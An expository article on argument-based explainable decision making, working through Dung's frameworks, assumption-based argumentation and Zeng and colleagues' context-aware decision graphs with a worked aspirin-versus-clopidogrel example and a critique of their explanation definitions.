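# Explaining an Agent's Decisions by the Arguments and Context Behind Them

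## Decisions, arguments and explanations

Argument-based decision making is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program chooses between options by building arguments for and against them and working out which arguments survive the objections. The program can then show a person the arguments behind its choice. Suppose a doctor uses such a program for a patient at risk of a blood clot. It recommends aspirin, and the doctor asks why it did not recommend clopidogrel, another drug that makes platelets less sticky. *Context-based and Explainable Decision Making with Argumentation* (Zeng, Fan and colleagues, 2018) models this case. Its program rejects clopidogrel because the drug is not safe for the patient, who is allergic to it, and is not cheap.

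Many explanation tools would give the doctor a list of inputs with a weight beside each: allergy record 0.6, price 0.2, stomach history 0.1. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) describes these attribution methods as linking inputs to outputs through weighted positive and negative relations. From such a list the doctor learns roughly how much the allergy counted, but not how it affected the decision. The argument shows that the allergy defeats the claim that the patient tolerates clopidogrel, and without that claim the drug does not count as safe. A doctor who knows that the allergy note belongs to another patient can therefore see where to object, and that the objection will not be enough to justify clopidogrel, because the complaint about cost still stands.

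This kind of answer requires a person or another program to express the relevant knowledge as rules and arguments, whereas many attribution methods need only a trained model and some inputs to vary.

### Attack and defence

Most work in the field builds on Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung took as a starting point the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best, and set out to define exactly when an argument has it. In this theory, known as abstract argumentation, the content of an argument does not matter. A framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation, *attacks*, which records which argument attacks which. Three definitions follow, all of them about a set S of arguments:

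- S is conflict-free if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- S defends an argument A if, for every argument B that attacks A, some member of S attacks B. (Dung's phrase is that A is "acceptable with respect to" S.)
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends every one of its members.

*Explaining rational decision making by arguing* (Toni, 2017) illustrates this with three arguments. Argument A is that I love Toulouse because it is nice and small. Argument B is that Toulouse is hardly small, with 500,000 people. Argument C is that it is small compared with London. B attacks A, C attacks B, and nothing attacks C.

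| Set | Conflict-free? | Attack left unanswered | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty set | yes | none | yes |
| {A} | yes | B on A | no |
| {B} | yes | C on B | no |
| {C} | yes | none | yes |
| {A, C} | yes | none | yes |
| {A, B}, {B, C} or {A, B, C} | no | – | no |

B defeats A unless C is also accepted, because C defeats B, the only objection to A. C is not itself a reason to love Toulouse, so an explanation that listed only the points in favour of the conclusion would omit the argument that defends it. Similarly, in part of the doctor's case, a history of gastritis counts against aspirin, and a stomach-protecting drug answers that objection.

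Competing options can each be admissible. Toni's other example has two arguments, one for having dinner at home and one for a restaurant, and each attacks the other. Each counterattacks its only attacker, so each is admissible by itself, but no admissible set contains both. Dung calls an admissible set a "preferred extension" if adding any more arguments would make it inadmissible, and the dinner example has two. A more cautious reasoner can use the grounded extension, built by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding whatever those defend, and repeating until there is nothing new to add. This gives C and then A in the Toulouse example, but nothing in the dinner example, where both arguments are attacked. Answering the objections to an option is therefore not enough to justify choosing it over a rival that is equally well defended.

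### Looking inside an argument

A doctor gains little from hearing that argument 12 defeats argument 7. To explain anything, a program needs arguments with contents, and the system that recommends aspirin gets them from assumption-based argumentation, a formalism of the 1990s that builds arguments out of rules and assumptions. An assumption is a statement that the program takes for granted until an argument contradicts it. Each assumption has a contrary, which is the statement that would contradict it. A cut-down version of the clopidogrel case needs one of each:

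- Rule: *clopidogrel is safe* ← *the patient tolerates clopidogrel*
- Assumption: *the patient tolerates clopidogrel*
- Contrary of that assumption: *the patient is allergic to clopidogrel*

The arrow points from the condition on the right to the conclusion on the left. The program builds an argument from the rule and the assumption, written {tolerates} ⊢ safe, with the assumptions to the left of the ⊢ symbol and the claim to the right. One argument attacks another exactly when its claim is the contrary of one of the other's assumptions.

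With no allergy on file, the program cannot build an argument for *allergic*, and {tolerates} ⊢ safe is admissible. If the allergy is entered as a fact, which the formalism treats as a rule without conditions, the program can build { } ⊢ allergic, which attacks the argument for safety. Every attack must target an assumption, and the new argument relies on none, so nothing can attack it. The argument that clopidogrel is safe is therefore no longer admissible. A link of this sort, which normally holds but which particular facts can cancel, is *defeasible*.

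Whether the doctor can dispute the allergy inside the system depends on whether the designer enters it as a fact or derives it from an assumption. Suppose the allergy instead follows from a note in the file and the assumption that the note is accurate. The doctor can then use a negative allergy test to attack that assumption, and the claim of safety is restored in the same way as A was in the Toulouse example. In the first version, the allergy was a fact, so someone would have had to edit the facts to take the test into account, however good the evidence.

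### From medical decision aids to a general framework

The idea of deciding by argument developed partly in medicine. In the preface to *Computational Models of Argument*, Toni, Polberg and colleagues (2022) credit a 1992 paper by Krause, Ambler and Fox with showing that argumentation could lead to principled decisions, in medicine and more generally. Fox worked at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, a British charity whose researchers had studied non-numerical methods of decision making since the early 1980s. The standard theory they wanted to replace weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. In *Arguing about beliefs and actions*, Fox and Parsons object that reliable probabilities are often hard to obtain, and that the gain from using numbers can be small compared with the restrictions they impose.

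Fox and Parsons's alternative is an argument with three parts: a claim, the grounds for it, and a sign. The entry (cancer : lost weight : +) means that the patient's weight loss raises confidence that she has cancer, though nobody can say by how much. A double plus marks a conclusive argument, and minus signs mark arguments against the claim. The simplest way to reach a verdict is to count the arguments on each side. Fox and Parsons acknowledge that a program with only a plus sign to go on cannot distinguish a strong supporting argument from a weak one.

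An example about Parsons's own career, a choice between concentrating on research and on teaching, shows the benefit. Teaching leads conclusively to being a good tutor, which leads conclusively to a senior university job. Good research leads conclusively to a job in industry, but concentrating on research only *supports* the claim that the research will be good. The two jobs are equally desirable, so teaching is the better choice. Anyone who asks why can find the weak link in the grounds of the argument and dispute it, whereas a single expected value for each career would not show this link.

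Later systems drew on several sources of information at once. In *Argumentation for Decision Support*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Modgil describe an agent called Drama that collects arguments about a patient's treatment from separate information agents.

Amgoud and Prade's *Explaining Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty by Argumentation* (2006) extended a related criticism to methods that do not use exact probabilities. Such methods compress the whole decision into one formula, so the user cannot find out why one option beat another. Their earlier paper, *Using Arguments for Making Decisions* (2004), had shown how a program could derive both a pessimistic and an optimistic choice from arguments. They published their general framework in 2009.

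*Using arguments for making and explaining decisions* (Amgoud and Prade, 2009) divides a program's decision-making into two steps. The program first builds arguments about what is true and arguments about the options, and tests them all for acceptability, following Dung's approach. It then compares the options in pairs, using only the arguments that passed. An argument for an option points to a goal the option is certain to achieve or an unwanted outcome it is certain to avoid. An argument against it points to a goal it is certain to miss or an unwanted outcome it is certain to cause.

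The second step needs a decision principle. A unipolar principle looks only at the arguments in favour, or only at those against. A bipolar principle uses both. A non-polar principle first merges everything about an option into one combined argument. The choice of principle can reverse the result. In the dinner example, suppose that two accepted arguments favour eating at home and one is against it, while one favours the restaurant and none is against it. Counting only the arguments in favour leads to eating at home, but counting only those against leads to the restaurant. The accepted arguments are the same in both cases, so a full explanation of the decision has to name the principle as well as the arguments. Zeng and colleagues use dominance, where a dominant option meets every goal that any option meets.

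Moraitis, Spanoudakis and Kakas, of the Paris firm Argument Theory, present rAIson, a platform for building argument-based decision agents. They report that developers can use it for complex real-life applications without writing code.

### Selecting a decision and justifying one

Amgoud and Prade point out that in everyday decisions, people can use arguments to select an option and to explain or justify one they have already adopted. A government spokesman, for example, explains and justifies decisions without helping to make them.

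If a program chose an option by weighing arguments, then reporting those arguments reports how it chose. If a neural network made the choice, a second program could still assemble good arguments for it afterwards. A reader who sees only the arguments cannot tell the two cases apart. *Argumentation and explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), a survey of the field, says that argumentation can show step by step how a system reaches a decision. That is true when the system used the arguments to decide, but otherwise it needs further proof.

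An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what produced the decision. It is *plausible* if it seems reasonable to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Imagine a hospital system that recommends whichever anti-clotting drug the pharmacy has most of, which today is aspirin. A separate module then searches the patient's file for a medical reason, finds an allergy to clopidogrel, and reports that the system chose aspirin because of it. This explanation is plausible to the doctor because the allergy is real and the medical reasoning is sound, but it is unfaithful because the allergy played no part in the choice. If the next patient is allergic to aspirin and the pharmacy's stock has not changed, the system will still recommend aspirin.

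An explanation can be faithful to a program's reasoning even when the decision is wrong. In the model of Zeng and colleagues, either drug is safe for a patient with gastritis if the patient also takes a proton pump inhibitor to protect the stomach and has no allergy to the treatment. They note that doctors still dispute the use of these inhibitors with clopidogrel. A program that cited this rule could report its reasoning exactly and still give contested medical advice, though the doctor would know which rule to contest.

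How far we can trust an argument-based explanation to be faithful depends on how its arguments relate to the system that makes the decision. Čyras and colleagues call an explanation intrinsic when the system itself reasons by argument, as in Amgoud and Prade's framework. They class the work of Zeng and colleagues as "complete" because it translates a decision graph, a diagram linking options to goals, into arguments. Zeng and colleagues prove that the translation always selects the same options as the graph. Other explanations are approximate, as when researchers extract rules from a group of neural networks and argue from those rules. Čyras and colleagues warn that the boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Still, an approximate translation can leave out what drove the decision, so its faithfulness needs to be tested.

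### The missing context

By 2018, a program could use arguments to make a decision and give those arguments as its reasons. But Zeng and colleagues wrote that existing argument-based methods had neither modelled context explicitly nor reasoned with it. They define context as the particular situation, environment or domain in which someone makes a decision. In explaining decisions, context means the facts of the particular situation that change which arguments apply or which goals matter most. An option can be good in one context and poor in another, and Zeng and colleagues cite evidence that people, too, judge arguments differently depending on unstated background knowledge.

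One of those methods, for example, described a decision with two tables of ones and zeros. The first recorded which options had which attributes, and the second recorded which attributes satisfied which goals. An option met a goal if it had at least one attribute that satisfied it. Neither table represented the patient. To account for an allergy, someone had to write a different table, in which a zero caused by the allergy looked the same as a zero that applied to every patient.

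This criticism is a little unfair to the earlier work. Fox and Parsons attached to each conclusion the facts and rules behind it, and described this as recording the context in which the deduction holds. That context includes a patient's weight loss. But their formalism has no separate way to mark which links would no longer hold for a different patient. The doctor who asked about clopidogrel needs to know this, because a drug ruled out by its price will also be ruled out for the next patient, while one ruled out by an allergy may not be.

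## How context changes which options meet the goals

Zeng and colleagues draw the decision as a graph and list the facts of the case separately, calling the combination a decision graph with context. The graph contains medical knowledge that applies to every patient, so it has to be drawn only once. The list changes with each patient, and a set of rules determines which facts break which links in the graph.

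### The graph and its context

Each node in the graph is an option, an attribute or a goal. An arrow, or edge, from an option to an attribute means the option has that attribute. An edge from an attribute to a goal means the attribute satisfies the goal, and one attribute can also lead to another. The edges never form a loop. Each edge is either strict, meaning it holds in every context, or defeasible.

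A decision graph with context is a triple ⟨N, E, C⟩ of nodes, edges and context. The context C contains facts, such as *gastritis*, and rules of the form "if these facts hold, this edge is inapplicable". The program applies the rules to the facts until nothing new follows, then ignores every edge the rules disabled. No rule can disable a strict edge.

Each edge also has a number, called its tag, which matters when several edges lead to the same node. Edges with the same tag are combined with AND, and different tags are combined with OR, so an option needs all the edges for at least one tag. A node is *reachable* from an option if, for at least one tag, every edge into the node with that tag is applicable and starts at the option or at a node already reachable from it. An option meets a goal if the goal is reachable from it.

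Zeng and colleagues prove that such a graph can also represent any decision that fits the older tables of ones and zeros. Each 1 in a table becomes an edge, and the edges into a goal get different tags because any one of them is enough to meet the goal.

### The patient with gastritis and an allergy

In the blood-clot case, the options are clopidogrel, aspirin and doing nothing, and the goals are *safe* and *cheap*. The graph has nine edges and places three attributes between the options and the goals: no allergy to the treatment, smaller expense, and reduced platelet adhesion, which makes clots less likely.

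| From | To | Type | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| clopidogrel | reduced platelet adhesion | strict | 1 |
| aspirin | reduced platelet adhesion | strict | 2 |
| clopidogrel | no allergy | defeasible | 1 |
| aspirin | no allergy | defeasible | 2 |
| aspirin | smaller expense | strict | 1 |
| doing nothing | smaller expense | strict | 2 |
| reduced platelet adhesion | safe | defeasible | 1 |
| no allergy | safe | strict | 1 |
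| smaller expense | cheap | strict | 1 |

Either drug alone reduces platelet adhesion, so the two edges into that attribute have different tags. The two edges into *safe* share a tag, so an option is safe only if it reduces platelet adhesion and the patient is not allergic to it. *Safe* therefore covers more than avoiding harm from the treatment, because a patient at risk of an untreated clot is also unsafe.

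Three rules determine when the defeasible edges fail:

- An allergy to clopidogrel disables the edge from clopidogrel to *no allergy*.
- An allergy to aspirin disables the edge from aspirin to *no allergy*.
- A history of gastritis, together with the absence of an inhibitor, disables the edge from *reduced platelet adhesion* to *safe*.

The patient has a history of gastritis and is allergic to clopidogrel, and the hospital has the inhibitor in stock. Only the first rule applies, and it disables one edge.

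Aspirin leads to smaller expense and then to *cheap* along strict edges, which no fact can cancel. It also reduces platelet adhesion, and it reaches *no allergy* because no aspirin allergy is on file. Both edges into *safe* are therefore applicable, and aspirin meets both goals. Doing nothing costs nothing, so it meets *cheap*, but it does not meet *safe* because it does not reduce platelet adhesion. Clopidogrel reduces platelet adhesion, but because of the allergy it cannot reach *no allergy*, which *safe* also requires. It also has no edge to smaller expense, so it meets neither goal. Aspirin is the only dominant option because it alone meets every goal that any option meets.

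### When the inhibitor runs out

Now suppose the hospital has run out of the inhibitor. The fact *inhibitor* changes to *no inhibitor*, while the graph, the rules and the other facts stay the same. The third rule now also applies, and it disables the edge from *reduced platelet adhesion* to *safe*.

| Option | Goals met with the inhibitor in stock | Goals met with the inhibitor out of stock |
|---|---|---|
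| aspirin | safe, cheap | cheap |
| doing nothing | cheap | cheap |
| clopidogrel | none | none |

Doing nothing has joined aspirin as a dominant option, even though it achieves no more than before. Dominance depends only on how an option compares with what the other options achieve. None of them is now safe, so doing nothing can be dominant without achieving *safe*.

The result also depends on where the designer attaches each rule. Both drugs reach *safe* through reduced platelet adhesion, so the shortage would make clopidogrel unsafe too, even for a gastritis patient with no allergy to it. In an earlier version of the case, Atkinson and colleagues attribute the risk of ulcers specifically to aspirin's acidity. Under their rule, clopidogrel is still medically acceptable for such a patient, though over budget.

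The formal definition of reachability also has a flaw. Zeng and colleagues build each AND group only from the edges that are still applicable, so a disabled edge drops out of the group instead of blocking it. Taken literally, the definition would make the shortage remove a requirement, so *no allergy* alone would be enough for *safe* and aspirin would remain the only dominant option. Their worked example, in which aspirin fails to meet *safe*, shows that they intend one disabled edge to block the whole group. The allergy rules avoid this problem because they act one step earlier. They make *no allergy* unreachable but leave its edge to *safe* in the group as an unmet requirement. A designer could treat gastritis the same way by adding an attribute such as *no stomach bleeding*, with a defeasible edge leading into it and a strict edge from it to *safe*.

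Fan and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations*, use the same definition in a later version of the graph but describe the tags differently. An edge tagged 1 now supports its target on its own, and only edges that share a higher tag work together. If the blood-clot graph kept its tags under this convention, clopidogrel would count as safe for a patient allergic to it when the inhibitor is in stock, because reduced platelet adhesion would be enough on its own.

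### Facts that nobody has recorded

The gastritis rule applies only if someone has entered *no inhibitor* as a fact. If nobody has checked the stock, the file contains neither *inhibitor* nor *no inhibitor*, so the rule does not apply and aspirin counts as safe for a patient with gastritis, just as it would if the inhibitor were in stock. The fact *inhibitor* is not a condition of any rule in the example, so deleting it changes nothing.

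Atkinson and colleagues' program has the opposite default. They write its medical knowledge in Prolog, a programming language in which *not* means that the program cannot prove something. Their rule finds a risk of gastric ulcers if the drug increases acidity, the patient has a history of gastritis, and the program cannot prove that the patient is on acid-reducing therapy. If a patient with a history of gastritis has no such therapy on file, the program assumes there is none and raises an objection to aspirin. Missing information can also favour aspirin, because the program proposes it whenever it cannot prove a reason against it. An unrecorded history of gastritis therefore raises no objection.

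The better default depends on what happens when it is wrong. If the program wrongly assumes that an inhibitor is in stock, the patient may bleed, whereas wrongly assuming that there is none means someone has to call the pharmacy. The rules of the decision graph cannot express the cautious default directly, because new facts can disable edges but never restore them. A hospital could get the same effect by entering *no inhibitor* for every patient until someone confirms the stock. Fan and Toni suggest a more flexible design, in which arguments could challenge the conditions that disable an edge, but leave it for future work.

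Another approach is to work out the result for every way the missing facts could turn out. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) describes incomplete argumentation frameworks, in which some arguments and attacks are certain and others may or may not exist. A result is stable if it stays the same however the uncertain parts turn out. An uncertain part is relevant if settling it can help make the result stable.

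In the blood-clot case, aspirin is dominant whether or not the inhibitor is in stock, so its dominance is stable. Its safety and the claim that doing nothing would be just as good are not stable, because both depend on the stock. A program that checked only aspirin's dominance would not show that the doctor needs to know the stock before giving aspirin to a patient with gastritis, so the program also has to check whether aspirin's safety is stable.

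*Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) examines whether settling a particular unknown is necessary for reaching stability in every situation. Such checks can be slow, because each independent unknown doubles the number of cases and twenty of them produce over a million. According to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, checking whether an argument is certain to stay in the grounded extension is coNP-complete, and checking whether an unknown is relevant to this is NP-complete. No known method is fast on every large problem of either kind.

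### Goals that are only met or unmet

When the inhibitor runs out, aspirin and doing nothing both miss *safe*, but for different reasons. Aspirin lowers the risk of a clot but may cause stomach bleeding, while doing nothing causes no bleeding but leaves the risk of a clot unchanged. The graph records only that each option misses the goal, so a risk of bleeding counts the same as forgoing a benefit. It doesn't record how likely or serious either outcome is.

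Earlier versions of the case did not allow this tie. *An Argumentation-Based Approach to Modeling Decision Support Contexts with What-If Capabilities* (Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues, 2009) traces the example to a 2004 paper by Modgil and Fox. In the 2009 version, doing nothing is an option and has the advantage of being cheap, but a final decision is acceptable only if it reduces blood clotting.

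Atkinson and colleagues also start with the option of doing nothing, which some treatment has to defeat. At one point in their example, every treatment faces an objection. Aspirin could cause an ulcer, and clopidogrel is over budget. Streptokinase, which helps the body disperse clots, has only a 30% chance (an invented figure) of working in a 72-year-old patient. If safety and cost both matter more than effectiveness, doing nothing is the only option left, and they call this unacceptable because it endangers the patient's health. Someone then has to exceed the budget or risk aspirin, judging its complications less threatening than the clot. The program avoids this choice by finding that an inhibitor would make aspirin safe.

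In Zeng and colleagues' graph, taking the inhibitor away again produces a tie between two dominant options, which hides how hard the choice between them is. A designer could show the difficulty by splitting *safe* into two goals, *lower clot risk* and *no harm from treatment*. With the inhibitor out of stock, aspirin would then meet *lower clot risk* and *cheap*, doing nothing would meet *no harm from treatment* and *cheap*, and clopidogrel would meet only *lower clot risk*. Neither aspirin nor doing nothing would be dominant, because each would miss a goal that the other met. The goals would still be all-or-nothing, so a one-in-ten chance of bleeding would count the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance.

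### Three standards for a good option

If no option is dominant, a program can report that there is no answer or apply a weaker standard. Fan and Toni define three standards, using G for the set of all goals and γ(d) for the set of goals that option d meets.

- An option d is strongly dominant if γ(d) = G, which means that it meets every goal.
- It is dominant if no other option meets a goal that d misses.
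- It is weakly dominant if there is no other option d′ with γ(d) ⊂ γ(d′), which means that no rival meets all the same goals and at least one more.

The versions of the blood-clot case give different results under these standards.

| Situation | Strongly dominant | Dominant | Weakly dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| inhibitor in stock | aspirin | aspirin | aspirin |
| out of stock, *safe* as one goal | none | aspirin, doing nothing | aspirin, doing nothing |
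| out of stock, *safe* split in two | none | none | aspirin, doing nothing |

Every strongly dominant option is dominant, and every dominant option is weakly dominant. Fan and Toni also prove that using a weaker test adds options only when no option passes the stricter one. Since there are finitely many options, at least one is always weakly dominant.

A tie also means different things under different standards. Dominant options always meet the same goals, so within the model it doesn't matter which one the doctor picks. If there are weakly dominant options but no dominant ones, at least two of them meet different goals, and picking one means giving something up. In the second row of the table, applying the strong standard would also have shown the doctor that no option was fully satisfactory, which the ordinary standard doesn't show.

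Context can change which standard of dominance an option meets. In Fan and Toni's example, a visitor to London wants somewhere convenient and cheap to stay, and can choose Imperial College's student halls or the Ritz. The halls are near and normally cost £50 a night, but in term time a rule disables the edge from the halls to that price. The Ritz is not convenient, and at £200 a night it counts as cheap only because of a promotional discount, so the edges from the price and the discount to *cheap* share a tag. Outside term time the halls meet both goals and are strongly dominant. In term time the halls meet only *convenient* and the Ritz meets only *cheap*, so neither is dominant but both are weakly dominant.

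The strong and weak standards correspond to established methods in decision theory. Strong dominance matches the conjunctive method, which sets a minimum for each requirement and rejects any alternative that falls below one of them. Fan and Toni take an example from a textbook, in which a graduate school requires international applicants to have at least 550 on an English test, 1200 on the GRE admissions test and a grade average of 3.0. The school rejects the applicant with the highest GRE score of the five, 1420, for a grade average of 2.8, and admits another with a GRE score of 1210. Decision theorists call this method non-compensatory because a strength in one area cannot make up for a shortfall in another. The result depends heavily on where the school sets its minimums, just as the result of a decision graph depends on what the designer counts as cheap or safe.

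Weak dominance corresponds to Pareto optimality, which rules out an alternative only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. It doesn't resolve trade-offs, so an option that meets a single goal remains even if a rival meets nine others but misses that one. In the last row of the table, aspirin rules out clopidogrel because both lower the clot risk but only aspirin is cheap. Aspirin and doing nothing both remain, and to choose between them the program would need information on whether preventing a clot matters more for this patient than avoiding a bleed.

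## Why an option was rejected: argument and context explanations

If a doctor asks why the program rejected clopidogrel, the decision graph shows only that clopidogrel meets neither goal and aspirin meets both. To get fuller reasons, Zeng and colleagues translate the graph into assumption-based argumentation. The program assumes that each option is dominant and then builds objections to that assumption. An objection that cannot be rebutted is a reason for rejecting the option.

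### From the graph to arguments

The translation uses four main types of assumption, each with its own contrary.

| Assumption | Contrary |
|---|---|
| option d is dominant | d is not dominant |
| d misses goal g | d meets g |
| another option meets g | no other option meets g |
| a defeasible edge applies | the context disables the edge |

Three of the rules do most of the work:

- *d is not dominant* ← *d misses g*, *another option meets g*
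- *d meets g* ← *g is reachable from d*
- *no other option meets g* ← *every other option misses g*

The program assumes that an option misses every goal, so even a good option faces one objection per goal. For example, one objection to aspirin is that it misses the goal *safe* while another option meets it. This objection doesn't rule out aspirin, because the program can also build an argument that aspirin is safe.

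The facts and rules of the context become rules of the argumentation framework. For the allergic patient, they produce an unattackable argument that the edge from clopidogrel to *no allergy* is disabled. When the context changes, the program updates only these rules.

### Why the translation picks the same options

Zeng and colleagues prove that an option is dominant exactly when the argument for its dominance is admissible. The proof works because every objection to an option d concerning a goal g rests on two assumptions, that d does not meet g and that another option does, so any reply must attack one of them.

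Suppose d is dominant. If d meets g, the argument that it does so defeats the first assumption. If d does not meet g, no other option meets it either, and the argument that none does defeats the second assumption. Every objection therefore has a reply. The replies are also compatible, because an argument that no other option meets a goal makes assumptions only about the other options, and an argument that d meets a goal cannot contradict those assumptions.

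Now suppose the argument for d's dominance is admissible. For each goal, some reply must defeat the objection, either by showing that d meets the goal or by showing that no other option does. So d meets every goal that any other option meets, which makes it dominant.

The published proof is a sketch that treats these replies as arguments without assumptions, but the argument that aspirin is safe assumes that certain defeasible edges apply. A full proof must also show that such an argument survives exactly when the goal is reachable in the graph.

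### The two objections to clopidogrel

Zeng and colleagues draw nine arguments for the case where the patient has the allergy and the inhibitor is in stock. R is the argument they want to explain, and the others attack R or one another.

| Argument | Claim | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| R | clopidogrel is dominant | – |
| A | clopidogrel is not dominant, because it misses *safe* and another option meets it | R |
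| B | clopidogrel is not dominant, because it misses *cheap* and another option meets it | R |
| C | clopidogrel meets *safe* | A |
| D | the allergy disables the edge from clopidogrel to *no allergy* | C |
| E | no other option meets *safe* | A |
| F | aspirin meets *safe* | E |
| G | no other option meets *cheap* | B |
| H | doing nothing meets *cheap* | G |

Nothing attacks D, F or H. The objection about safety, A, has two possible replies, but D defeats one and F defeats the other. The objection about cost, B, has only one possible reply, G, and H defeats it. No path in the graph leads from clopidogrel to *cheap*, so the program cannot build an argument that clopidogrel is cheap. Both objections therefore stand, and R is not admissible.

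### Removing arguments until clopidogrel wins

An argument explanation is a minimal set of arguments whose removal would make R admissible. Minimal means that every argument in the set is needed, so explanations can differ in size. Zeng and colleagues adapt the definition from *On Explanations for Non-Acceptable Arguments* (Fan and Toni, 2015).

Removing A, D or F deals with the objection about safety. Removing A deletes the objection itself, removing D restores the argument that clopidogrel is safe, and removing F restores the argument that no other option is safe. In the published graph, removing B or H deals with the objection about cost. Combining one removal for each objection gives the six explanations that Zeng and colleagues list: {A, B}, {A, H}, {B, D}, {B, F}, {D, H} and {F, H}.

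However, the graph omits the argument that aspirin meets *cheap*, which we can call H′. Aspirin is cheap too, as Zeng and colleagues confirm in their worked example. G relies on aspirin not being cheap, so H′ also attacks G. Removing H alone leaves the objection about cost in place, so the three sets that contain H must also include H′.

| Published set | Corrected set | What the removal amounts to |
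|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | {A, B} | both objections disappear |
| {B, D} | {B, D} | the allergy no longer matters, and the objection about cost disappears |
| {B, F} | {B, F} | aspirin is not safe either, and the objection about cost disappears |
| {A, H} | {A, H, H′} | the objection about safety disappears, and neither rival is cheap |
| {D, H} | {D, H, H′} | the allergy no longer matters, and neither rival is cheap |
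| {F, H} | {F, H, H′} | aspirin is not safe either, and neither rival is cheap |

In the last row, clopidogrel becomes dominant without getting any better. It still meets no goals, but neither does anything else.

The drawing also simplifies C and F by having each rely on both links into *safe*. The published rules would create a separate argument for each link, which would change the list again. They would also keep the flaw in the definition of reachability, which the combined arguments in the drawing avoid.

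None of the six sets includes a fall in the price of clopidogrel, although that would answer the objection about cost. A lower price would add a new argument to the graph, and these explanations can only remove arguments. Fan and Toni mention a different approach by Sakama, in which each explanation pairs a set of arguments to remove with a set to add.

### Extracting the context

Argument D comes from the fact that the patient is allergic to clopidogrel and the rule that this allergy disables the edge. If such an argument belongs to an argument explanation, Zeng and colleagues call the facts and rules behind it a context explanation. Here, they explain that clopidogrel does not meet *safe* because the patient is allergic to it.

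Zeng and colleagues interpret the argument explanations to mean that clopidogrel is not dominant because it does not meet *safe* or *cheap*. A program could produce that explanation by comparing the goals that each option meets, without building any arguments. The context explanation adds the allergy, so the doctor can see that one of the two failures is specific to this patient, which a list of goals would not show.

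Some rejected options have no context explanation. With the inhibitor in stock, doing nothing is rejected in favor of aspirin because doing nothing does not reach *safe*. No path connects the two in any context, so the facts about this patient did not disable a path. The doctor can conclude that doing nothing would not reach *safe* for any patient.

A missing context explanation can also mislead. Suppose the inhibitor runs out while the patient is still allergic to clopidogrel. No option is now safe, so being unsafe no longer counts against any of them, and clopidogrel loses only on cost. The corrected graph then has two argument explanations, {B} and {H, H′}, and neither includes the allergy. They correctly explain why clopidogrel is not dominant, but a doctor who read only them might think price was the drug's only problem. A medical program should therefore show a dangerous allergy whether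 or not it affected the choice.

### If the patient had no allergy

A natural way to test a reason is to change it and see whether the decision changes. Suppose an allergy test shows that the patient can take clopidogrel, and someone deletes the allergy from the facts. This removes argument D, so C stands and counters the objection about safety. The objection about cost is unaffected.

| Option | Goals met with the allergy | Goals met without the allergy |
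|---|---|---|
| aspirin | safe, cheap | safe, cheap |
| clopidogrel | none | safe |
| doing nothing | cheap | cheap |

Aspirin is still the only dominant option. Clopidogrel isn't even weakly dominant, because aspirin meets the goal that clopidogrel meets, plus one more. The allergy explains why clopidogrel did not meet the goal *safe*, but not, by itself, why the program rejected it.

Zeng and colleagues' sentence about the allergy is accurate, since it mentions only the goal *safe*. But as an answer to "Why not clopidogrel?", it suggests that a negative allergy test would change the recommendation. This is because the definition of context extracts D but not B from a set such as {B, D}, even though both must be removed to make clopidogrel dominant.

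If clopidogrel were also cheap, {D} would be an argument explanation by itself, and deleting the allergy would make clopidogrel tie with aspirin. A program can tell the two cases apart by deleting the facts in the context explanation and recomputing the decision. If the option still loses, the program should give the remaining reason too: "Clopidogrel is unsafe because of the allergy, and without the allergy it would still lose to aspirin on cost."

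### Necessary and sufficient reasons

The test shows that the allergy was not necessary for the rejection, but it could still have been sufficient. In *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, Borg and Bex (2020) call an argument necessary for a rejection if it is relevant and removing it would make the rejected argument acceptable. They call a set of arguments sufficient if accepting the set guarantees the rejection. A single direct attacker is always sufficient, while more distant arguments may be sufficient only in combination.

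A and B are each sufficient for rejecting clopidogrel. Neither is necessary, because the other would remain, and no other argument is necessary either. Borg and Bex prove that a rejection can lack a necessary argument only when the rejected argument has at least two direct attackers. If it had just one, removing that attacker would leave the argument unattacked.

The allergy alone is not sufficient, because it leaves open the reply that no other option is safe. The set {D, F} is sufficient because it defeats both replies to the objection about safety. So as long as aspirin is safe, the allergy would rule out clopidogrel at any price. The price would also rule it out without the allergy. When two reasons are each enough, changing one at a time makes both look irrelevant, so a program that reported only necessary reasons would report nothing here.

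Borg and Bex return to the subject in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation* (2024), where they also examine the premises within arguments. A premise shared by two objections can be necessary even when neither objection is necessary itself. For example, if a hospital's objections on safety and on cost both depended on the same outdated drug database, correcting the database could answer both. Borg and Bex use necessity and sufficiency to reduce long explanations to their core reasons in an example based on a system that the Netherlands Police use.

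### Choosing among the explanations

A program that finds six argument explanations has to choose which to show. Only two of clopidogrel's six contain the allergy, so a program that picked one at random would usually omit the context. Fan and Toni discuss a similar choice in an abstract example. An argument a has one attacker, b. Two other arguments attack b, but argument e attacks both of them. Removing either b or e makes a admissible. Someone could call e the root cause, or could say that e no longer matters once b is removed. Fan and Toni conclude that the choice is difficult and "possibly application-dependent".

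For a doctor, {B, D} seems more useful than {A, B}. Both sets deal with the same two objections, but D points to a fact in the patient's file that the doctor can check. A hospital's purchasing department might prefer the sets that contain H and H′ because they compare the costs of the options.

Fan and Toni also consider removing attacks instead of arguments. This can make a difference when two objections to an option attack each other. Removing arguments means removing both objections, but removing one objection's attack on the option is enough, because that objection then defends the option against the other. The two approaches give matching explanations in clopidogrel's graph.

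The number of argument explanations can grow quickly because each explanation combines one way of dealing with each surviving objection. An option with five such objections and three separate ways to deal with each would have 3⁵ = 243 explanations.

Niskanen and Järvisalo (2020), in *Smallest Explanations and Diagnoses of Rejection in Abstract Argumentation*, call these sets diagnoses, since removing one repairs the problem. They use "explanation" for a set that keeps the argument rejected no matter which of the remaining arguments someone adds back. Niskanen and colleagues (2022) note in *Computing SMUSes of QBFs* that each minimal explanation in this sense is a hitting set of the minimal diagnoses, meaning that it contains at least one member of each. Each minimal diagnosis is also a hitting set of the minimal explanations.

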